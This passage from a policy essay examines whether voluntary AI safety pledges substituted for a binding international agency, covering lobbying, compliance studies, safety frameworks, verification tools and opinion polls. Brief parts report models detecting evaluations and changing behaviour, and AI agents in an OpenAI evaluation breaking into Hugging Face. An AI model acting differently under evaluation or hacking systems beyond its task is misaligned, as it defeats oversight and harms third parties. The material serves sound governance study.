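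Brockman's donations make OpenAI's interests harder to determine. The donations were personal, and by September 2026 the company itself was calling for binding national rules. But Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and made that call on its behalf, had helped found Leading the Future, according to Hashim and Irwin. OpenAI's president, lobbyists and staff evidently wanted different things, and the company agreed with different ones at different times.

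Neither side relied much on the 2023 and 2024 pledges in these elections. Opponents of state laws objected to a patchwork of rules and cited competition with China. An industry using pledges to forestall regulation would have mentioned them more often.

### Leaders who asked for binding rules

Several of the companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 had already asked for regulation. In May, OpenAI's Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both called for a new US agency that would license the most capable models. Google, which also signed, argued against a new national regulator. It told the Commerce Department in June that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields, with a technical agency to support them.

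Inflection, another of the seven, still asked for an international body after signing the pledge. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, published in autumn 2023, supported both the voluntary code and an "IPCC-style" body to establish what frontier models could do. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had argued for the idea in *Foreign Affairs* that August. But a scientific panel issues no orders, so companies could support one without giving up much.

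Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further in 2025 and proposed an international research centre together with an inspectorate like the IAEA. In July 2026, Anthropic asked for national powers similar to those in OpenAI's 2023 proposal. Governments would be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies and, as a last resort, "slow or block the deployment" of models that could cause a catastrophe.

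A company risks little by publicly supporting regulation when no government is about to act, so its support deserves more weight when it spends money on the cause or accepts a rule with inconvenient details. Anthropic's $40 million and its support for SB 53 meet that standard at the national level. They also fit its commercial interests, much as a ban on CFCs suited DuPont. Anthropic may have acted from both conviction and commercial interest, and which mattered more makes little difference to the question of what it wanted.

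### The slowdown statements of 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August, and that the meeting led to a new voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. If voluntary arrangements satisfied company leaders' demand for something stronger, the leaders should have pressed for it less after this framework.

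Voluntary company commitments did not take the place of binding international institutions. On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities," he wrote (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The whole sequence took nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

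Amodei's plan combined pledges with government action. Companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including access to offices and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do this. Democratic governments would help developers coordinate, then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China's. A few days earlier, OpenAI had called for binding national rules and supported compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

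The others did not agree on everything. Altman said in October that he and Anthropic still differed over regulation and that AI's benefits justified accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*). He had also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start the safety work. But Amodei thought the companies needed some government help, and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

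Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now makes Grok. The subscribers argued that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors and that slower progress would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to any company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules. To win, they would have to show that the companies had made an agreement, and similar statements on social media may not be enough to prove it.

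Whatever its outcome, the suit shows a limit of voluntary pledges. The White House and Seoul commitments were legally safe partly because they asked companies to give up little that customers would miss. A promise to hold back better products would matter most in a race, but it would also look most like a cartel. US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The leading developers can therefore ask together for a binding slowdown with much less legal risk than if they agreed on a voluntary one.

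The companies are unlikely to get either regulation or an antitrust exemption from the current US government. Trump dismissed the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

### Which companies lose from which rules

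An international agency with the powers that OpenAI described in 2023 would have affected companies in different ways.

Under the agency, leading developers would have had inspectors in their offices and might have had to delay valuable products, but they would also have had some assurance that their competitors faced the same delays. The 2026 statements suggest that some developers came to value this assurance highly, so they may not have gained from the agency's absence.

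**Smaller developers** below the threshold would have been exempt, as most would have been under SB 1047. Those that hoped to cross it would have faced costs that larger rivals could more easily afford. Smaller developers also have reason to dislike voluntary arrangements if larger companies negotiate them in private. Nolan reported that they were unhappy about the August 2026 framework, whose details Washington had not published. Investors in small companies have similar interests, which helps to explain why Andreessen Horowitz fought both SB 1047 and state laws in general. NOTUS listed Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, among the other donors to Leading the Future in 2025.

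Open-weight developers have the most to fear from an authority that can limit deployment. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or add safeguards, so an inspector who doubted its safety would have to block its release. Meta opposed SB 1047 and the EU code. It also built its own political network, which had spent $1.6 million on candidates by early March 2026, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026). Mistral had similar reasons to oppose duties on foundation models in 2023.

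**Chipmakers** sell to all of these companies and earn more when the companies race each other. Nvidia's White House pledge covered AI models and did not limit chip sales. When the Biden administration announced worldwide limits on AI chip exports in January 2025, Nvidia publicly attacked them, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May. Anthropic, one of the largest users of AI chips, wants tighter export controls. An agency that tracked computing power, as OpenAI proposed, would have needed to know where Nvidia's chips went.

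There is therefore no single answer to whether the industry gained from having pledges instead of an agency. Nvidia and Meta very probably did. Whether Anthropic and OpenAI did depends on how much they would have given up to slow their rivals, and the answer may have changed between 2023 and 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum and less visible influence

On the day the Frontier Model Forum launched, critics accused it of being a way to avoid stronger regulation, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*. Emily Bender, a linguist who also criticised the White House commitments, said there that "the regulation needs to come externally". Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby".

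The Forum does not lobby, and its members have often disagreed about laws. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. All four belonged to the Forum by then, so it could hardly have led a common campaign against the bill. It is more plausible that the Forum influences what laws contain. Mark Fagan, who studies lobbying at Harvard, told Confino that legislators would have to rely on companies' knowledge because "regulators will always be behind". In the same week, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded". Because the Forum publishes best practices for safety testing, it is well placed to help write that test, whatever its founders intended.

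Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked how industry might capture regulation, meaning turn it to private benefit at the public's expense. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned their influence over the media.

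These numbers reflect what experts noticed and chose to mention, so they do not measure how effective each method was. The study also predates the large election spending of 2025 and 2026, which might have moved advocacy up the list. Still, pledges are best suited to agenda-setting. The White House commitments gave the G7 much of its agenda, which never included an inspectorate, and companies did not have to argue against one to keep it off.

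### Benefit, intention and effect

The evidence differs in quality on whether companies benefited from the absence of an agency, wanted it or caused it.

Every frontier developer avoided international licences and inspections between 2023 and 2026. Some companies benefited from this, but it is doubtful that others did. Companies would have avoided these rules even if rivalry between the United States and China were the only reason for their absence, so the fact that some companies gained is not evidence of the cause.

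The documents show what companies wanted only from domestic and European law. OpenAI wanted lighter duties under the AI Act, and later wanted voluntary agreements to count in place of state requirements. Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted a code of conduct in place of duties on foundation models. These preferences make it more likely that the same companies would have resisted strict international rules if someone had drafted them. But none of these documents records a company lobbying against an international agency. Company leaders mostly spoke favourably about one in public, though they gave up nothing by doing so.

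The weakest evidence is for the claim that pledges caused binding rules to fail. The EU adopted its AI law over the objections of governments that preferred a code. SB 1047 failed, but its sponsor was the one citing the pledges. The US Senate almost unanimously rejected federal preemption of state AI laws. These cases don't rule out that pledges helped prevent the creation of an international agency, which would have needed far more political support than any of these laws and could have failed if it lost a small part of that support. Companies that wanted to stop an agency had little reason to spend money opposing it while the US government was telling other countries that new UN institutions were premature.

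## How far the pledges were kept, and what an agency would have added

If companies had kept every promise, an international agency would have had less to do, and people who stopped asking for one would have had a good reason. Researchers have checked whether companies kept the White House and Seoul commitments, but had to rely almost entirely on what the companies chose to publish.

### Scores for the White House commitments

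Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the official text. One indicator is whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. The researchers searched all 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

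The average score was about 53%.

| Company | Share of indicators met | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability | 37% each | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

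Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no perfect score the average could not exceed 20.8%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies to show that they had tested for every danger the text lists.

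A company can score zero without having broken its promise. Apart from the commitment to publish reports on their models, the companies never agreed to show the public what they were doing. A company that guards its weights well may still score zero because it says nothing about its security, since the details would help a thief. Some signatories also score zero because they develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect.

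High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking and similar tools was 92%, but many companies scored without effort because they make no models that generate sound or images. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%. All 16 companies scored for joining an information-sharing body because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, scored for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse there.

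The six Forum members took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that the Forum made its members more careful, because it admits only companies with a record of safety work, and its members are also the large developers that the commitments suit best. Some members also gained a point for membership itself, which the researchers counted as a way of sharing information about risks.

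The study cannot show what the 16 companies would have done without the pledge, because nobody scored them before July 2023 and there was no comparison group of companies that never signed. For example, all 16 published what their models can do, which any company selling a product would want to do anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show what they changed because of it.

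Yes-or-no indicators also give little information about how well companies kept their commitments. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

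### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Ten had missed at least one part of the promise, and six of those ten received an F. The other six had met every part, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), a survey by the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague even in those six frameworks.

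METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2025. The number was still 12 in December, and by then 20 companies had signed. The table follows the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status in December 2025 | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
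| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

These counts provide the best evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Since METR had counted twelve by March, at least seven companies apparently published theirs in the first three months of the year, around the deadline. The EU's AI Act gave some of them another reason to write one, but its duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August.

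None of the eight remaining companies published a framework in the following nine months, and they faced no consequences for missing the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight.

Nobody appears to have published a full count since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had none either. Among the Chinese developers in the index, signing made no visible difference to whether a company had a framework. Z.ai says it follows government guidance on the gravest risks, so Chinese regulation probably matters more to it than its Seoul pledge.

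### How the frameworks changed

Companies have revised their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a second in October 2024 and a third in February 2026, with several smaller revisions in between and since.

The Future of Life Institute said the third version retreated from Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause, and urged the company to reverse the change. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and that some had made stopping depend on what their competitors did.

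The institute wants much tighter control of AI, and it gives companies credit in its index for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so its grades partly measure agreement with its views. But the promises to pause are in published documents that anyone can compare, and the institute's seven outside reviewers included both critics of the industry and people who advise it.

In other respects the frameworks became more demanding. Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that manipulate people, pursue aims their developers did not intend, or are used only inside the company. Meta explained in more detail how it identifies risks. Anthropic committed to third-party audits. The institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, so the laws that grew out of the pledges may now be doing more to improve the frameworks than the pledges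 themselves.

The loosening matters more for a comparison with an agency, because the power to stop a dangerous model was the strongest in OpenAI's 2023 proposal. The Seoul promise to hold back such a model made no exception for a company whose rivals carried on, but the text allows changes that a company explains publicly. A pause that depends on competitors could therefore be read as a breach or as a permitted revision, and no one has the authority to decide which it is.

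Companies also differ in who would make the decision. The institute reported that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

The revisions support Wasil's warning about companies with close rivals and make the real pledges more like the reciprocal agreements that Han and colleagues modelled. In the model, though, each side can see whether the other has kept its commitment. A developer that will pause only if its competitors pause needs a way to know what they are doing inside their laboratories.

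### What the Frontier Model Forum has done

The companies promised in July 2023 to share information about dangers, but the Forum's members did not sign a formal agreement to do so until March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; attempts to steal or tamper with models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Companies that receive information may use it only for safety and security.

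In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and it planned to invite other frontier developers to take part. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how much members shared or whether anyone held back something important.

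Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still described an information exchange among the Forum's six members. The 2023 commitment had covered sharing with governments as well as other companies, but the Forum was only exploring how to share with governments. xAI and every Chinese developer were still not part of the exchange.

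The Forum has also funded research through the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Regulators and academic researchers can use the test, and an inspectorate would need a tool of this kind.

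The Forum's revenue, however, was only $3 million in the 2025 financial year. It has run the fund itself since the fund's first manager announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Four of the six company representatives on the Forum's board hold policy or public affairs posts. The Forum, which finances independent tests of frontier models, therefore answers to the companies that make them.

### The agency's functions compared

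The table compares the powers in OpenAI's 2023 proposal with what companies had promised by December 2026.

| Function of the proposed agency | What the pledges provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect large AI projects | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access like that of employees | A right of entry that the company cannot withdraw |
| Order audits | Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors | A legal duty to accept an audit, and a date for finishing it |
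| Check compliance with safety standards | Each company tests its models against its own thresholds; the Forum publishes best practices | One standard for all, and someone to judge whether a company meets it |
| Restrict deployment | Companies' own promises to hold a model back, which four leading developers have weakened | Power to stop a release against the company's wishes |
| Set security requirements | A promise to protect unreleased model weights | A minimum level of protection, and proof that companies meet it |
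| Track computing power | Nothing | The whole function |

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its supporters described the commitments as "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

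Other recent pledges have the same gap. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French declaration that promises ways to shut AI systems down. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the declaration lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This body could supply the common standard that the table shows as missing, but the largest developers would write it.

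National governments have more power over releases than the pledges give them. An order that President Trump signed in 2026 invites developers to give security agencies early access to their most capable models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order does not let the government approve or block a launch. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export-control law to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, the Future of Life Institute reported. Anthropic had released the model with safeguards and evidently thought them sufficient. The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model without an international agency, and that it can do so for its own reasons, under a law that was not written for AI safety.

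### Why verification needs a third party

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 technical tools for governing AI models once they are in use, such as usage records, identity checks on customers and off-switches. It assesses how useful each would be in four settings, depending on who is in charge.

| Setting | Central tools | Supporting tools | Irrelevant tools | Impossible to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
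| Cloud providers and AI marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| National regulation | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement between states | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Self-regulation ranked weakest. Twelve tools could support it because the big companies already use them, but a promise to keep using them adds little and does not bind companies that don't make it. The only tool central to self-regulation was access to a model's written reasoning, which a company can choose to reveal without a law requiring it.

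The three impossible tools all prove what a computer has done. The first is a signed record, issued by secure hardware, of the model it ran. The second is a mathematical proof that a company carried out a calculation correctly, which doesn't reveal the model. The third is a certificate that the chip attaches to the work. Each is useful only if someone both sides trust can check the proof, because a company that checks its own certificate proves nothing to its competitors. States that sign an agreement can set up a shared authority to check the proofs, and the signed record of which model ran then becomes one of the central tools.

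Part of this result follows from Ansari's definitions. Ansari assumes that self-regulation has no independent body to certify claims, but acknowledges that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise the ratings. The auditors promised for December 2026 are therefore a test of how far voluntary arrangements can go. The ratings also depend heavily on one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the tools, but only for how close they were to practical use.

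The study supports binding rules in general more clearly than it supports an international agency. National regulators had more central tools than states acting together, because they can give direct orders to companies on their territory. An agreement between states was better at verification and at following AI services across borders. If the main danger is a careless American company, American law could prevent most of the harm. But a pause that the United States and China both had to trust would need verification that neither country's law can provide.

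### Limits on what an agency could have done

The comparison is too favorable to the agency, because it sets real pledges beside an institution that was only proposed in a blog post. Its member states would have decided its powers, and any state could have refused to join. Ansari found no tool that would work adequately against a capable government determined to run its own models in secret.

The plan to track computing power would also work less well now. In 2023 the most capable models were generally those trained with the most computing power, so an inspector could have looked for very large training runs. Developers can now get much more out of a model by giving it extra computing power each time it answers, so a model could stay below a training threshold and still become dangerous in use. An agency designed in 2023 would have needed new methods by 2026, although it would have had the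 staff and legal authority to develop them.

Inspectors might also have struggled to interpret what they saw. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. Any agency would have faced it, as company testers do, so a right of entry would not have guaranteed a reliable safety assessment.

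The Forum makes a different argument for leaving some work to companies. In its May 2026 brief, it warned that developers will share less if what they reveal can lead to penalties or trigger a duty to report. This argument serves its members' interests, but it is plausible and fits McCarty's model. Other industries have dealt with the problem without leaving it to the companies. According to Ansari, aviation keeps the reporting of safety problems separate from legal liability, and bodies independent of both airlines and regulators carry out investigations.

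### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No international body had the authority to investigate. OpenAI controlled most of the evidence and led its own response, as was normal. Two months earlier, the Forum had described incident response as work for the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams, with government agencies joining in serious cases.

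METR published an independent investigation in August. As a private organisation, it had no power to demand records and could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it from inside the company. Public authorities had legal powers, but mostly general ones. Prosecutors can investigate a computer break-in whoever or whatever carries it out, and a state can sue, as California did in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A court can force a company to hand over documents, but it works slowly, and it decides whether that company broke the law rather than what other developers should change.

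An inspectorate with the powers OpenAI once proposed could have begun investigating without the company's permission. It could have sent its own staff within days, secured the records, required other developers to check for the same weakness, and passed its findings to every member government. It is uncertain whether it would have done this well.

### Doing the work and satisfying the demand

A pledge can take an agency's place by doing the agency's work or by convincing people that someone is already doing it, and it can do either without the other. Forum members exchange jailbreaks, which an agency might have organised, but they do so in confidence, so the exchange is unlikely to have reassured many voters. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model was public and easy to understand. Of the pledges, it sounded most like a power an agency would have, but the leading developers have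 since weakened it without any penalty.

The low scores and missing frameworks don't show whether the pledges displaced an institution, because people respond to what they believe a pledge will achieve, usually before anyone has checked whether it does. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, citizens benefit only if the restraint is real. Anyone who stopped pressing for an agency in 2024 because the leading developers had promised to stop at a danger threshold fared worse than the citizens in that model. The promise had been weakened by 2026, and they would have had to start the campaign again.

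## Whether demand for binding institutions fell after the pledges

If the pledges satisfied demand for binding rules, that demand should have fallen after July 2023, then risen again as companies missed the Seoul deadline in February 2025 and weakened their promises to pause. Polls are the most direct test, but few pollsters asked about international rules, and even fewer asked the same question more than once.

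### Polls from the month of the pledges

The best-known figure from that summer is that 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. It was published in August 2023 but measures opinion just before the White House commitments. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, YouGov interviewed the 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July, and the companies made their pledges on the last of those days. Demand for regulation was already high. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 56% of the same voters supported a federal agency for AI and 14% opposed one.

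On 24 July, three days after the announcement, Ipsos asked 1,000 adults about the pledges. *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reports that large majorities liked the individual promises, and 77% supported the one on security testing. People were split on whether they trusted companies to keep their word (48% did and 42% did not), but 71% wanted Congress to turn the commitments into law. Ipsos did not ask about a treaty, but this result is what the stepping-stone claim predicts, at least for domestic law, since the pledges gave people a specific list they could ask legislators to enact.

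Only 32% of those adults had heard of the White House agreement. Among people who had recently used an AI chatbot, 63% had heard of it and 80% wanted it to become law. If news of the pledges had satisfied people, the better-informed group should have been less likely to want a law. But chatbot users differed from other people in many ways, including education and enthusiasm for AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

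The low awareness also limits how far the pledges could have moved national opinion. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, a broad but shallow pledge cut support for regulation by 15 points among bird conservationists. If the AI pledges had the same effect on the 32% who had heard of them, national support would have fallen by about 5 points (0.32 × 15). With a more realistic effect of 3 points, it would have fallen by about 1 point, which no ordinary poll could detect.

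### Comparing polls three years apart

In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 1,007 likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but it included counterarguments with most of the options and published the full wording.

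Polls by less committed organisations had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought too much. Verasight found in June that 80% of adults would let the federal government block the release of a risky system, a national version of the strongest power in OpenAI's 2023 proposal.

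None of this shows a change, because the 2026 questions differed from the 2023 ones. Two of the AI Policy Institute's figures do seem to fall. The share of voters more concerned than excited about AI was 62% in July 2023 and 56% in June 2026. In the institute's *AIPI Survey*, apparently from May 2024, 73% agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves, down from 82%. A supporter of the substitution claim could read both figures as signs that the pledges had reassured people.

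The differences are too small to support that reading. The institute had switched from YouGov's panel to others, and the choice of panel can matter a great deal. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the same questions to two American samples, and 66% of one supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the other (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). Wording matters even more. In the institute's June 2026 survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in an earlier American survey, 71% of people supported regulation that slows AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead, so the two figures add up to more than 100%.

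### A question in the same words

YouGov asked American adult citizens, both before and after the pledges, whether each of a long list of industries should be more regulated, less regulated or neither. The table combines YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2023 and 2024) and *Industry Regulation* (2026).

| Answer | February 2023 | September 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: much more regulated | 33% | 49% | 59% |
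| AI: somewhat more regulated | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| AI: no change | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| AI: somewhat or much less regulated | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| AI: not sure | 16% | 14% | 8% |
| Banking and finance: more regulated (both answers) | 50% | 53% | 54% |

Total support for more regulation of AI rose from 58% to 72% and then to 79%. The gain came entirely from people who wanted much more regulation. A general turn towards regulation cannot explain the rise, because YouGov's *Americans prefer more regulation of major industries* found that AI was an exception and that views on most industries had hardly changed by September 2024.

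This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the substitution claim, in which the public heard the promises and lost interest in rules. The later part of the series fits the claim no better. Support rose by 14 points in the 19 months that included both the White House and Seoul commitments, and by 7 points in the following 18 months, when companies missed the Seoul deadline and began to loosen their frameworks. If lost credibility had released a pent-up demand, the second rise should have been the larger one. (By then there were fewer people left to persuade, which would slow any rise.)

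YouGov did not ask the question between February 2023 and September 2024, so the series has no reading close to the White House announcement in July 2023. In the first five months of that gap, several things happened that could have raised support sharply, including the spread of ChatGPT and the public warnings about extinction. Ipsos found that the share of Americans who expected AI to change society fundamentally grew by 15 points between April and July 2023. The table would look the same if support for regulation had climbed to 75% by early July, dropped after the announcement and recovered to 72% a year later.

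Other repeated surveys also show demand rising, with the same weakness. In Britain, *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) reported that 62% of people surveyed in November 2022 chose "laws and regulations" as something that would make them more comfortable with AI. The share was 72% in the next wave, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). American support for banning sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, although Pauketat and colleagues urge caution about trends in their data. The rise also began well before the pledges. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* (2023) reported that Americans increasingly agreed between 2018 and early 2023 that AI needs careful management.

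Trust in the companies barely changed after the pledges began to fail. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies on AI, the same share as in 2024. Over those two years, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. People who want more rules but doubt the government's ability to make them might have been open to an international body, or they might have doubted that too.

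### Opinion on international rules

No pollster appears to have asked about a treaty or an international agency in the same words before and after July 2023. The existing surveys show majorities in favour at every date, but the proposals they cover differ widely.

The Sentience Institute, an American research non-profit, ran its AIMS survey between April and July 2023 and found that 64% of Americans supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. In the poll that ended on the day of the White House pledges, 60% of respondents wanted international regulation of military AI similar to that of nuclear weapons, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*. Three months later, just before the Bletchley summit, YouGov surveyed the British public for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 78% favoured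 a global watchdog for AI development (*Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 2023). The White House pledges had evidently not persuaded the British public that a watchdog was unnecessary, though many respondents had probably never heard of them.

The most careful of these surveys, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (mid-2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking their opinion. Even after hearing the case against it, 74% wanted the United States to seek a treaty banning weapons that fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. Republicans were about as favourable as Democrats. But people can picture a weapon that chooses its own targets unusually clearly, and they may care less about a model that could help someone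 make a virus.

Support is weaker when the question is broader or forces a choice. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute compared support for 15 measures across the two parties. Coordinating with allies on standards, which would not have to be binding, had the lowest overall support, at 55% to 26%.

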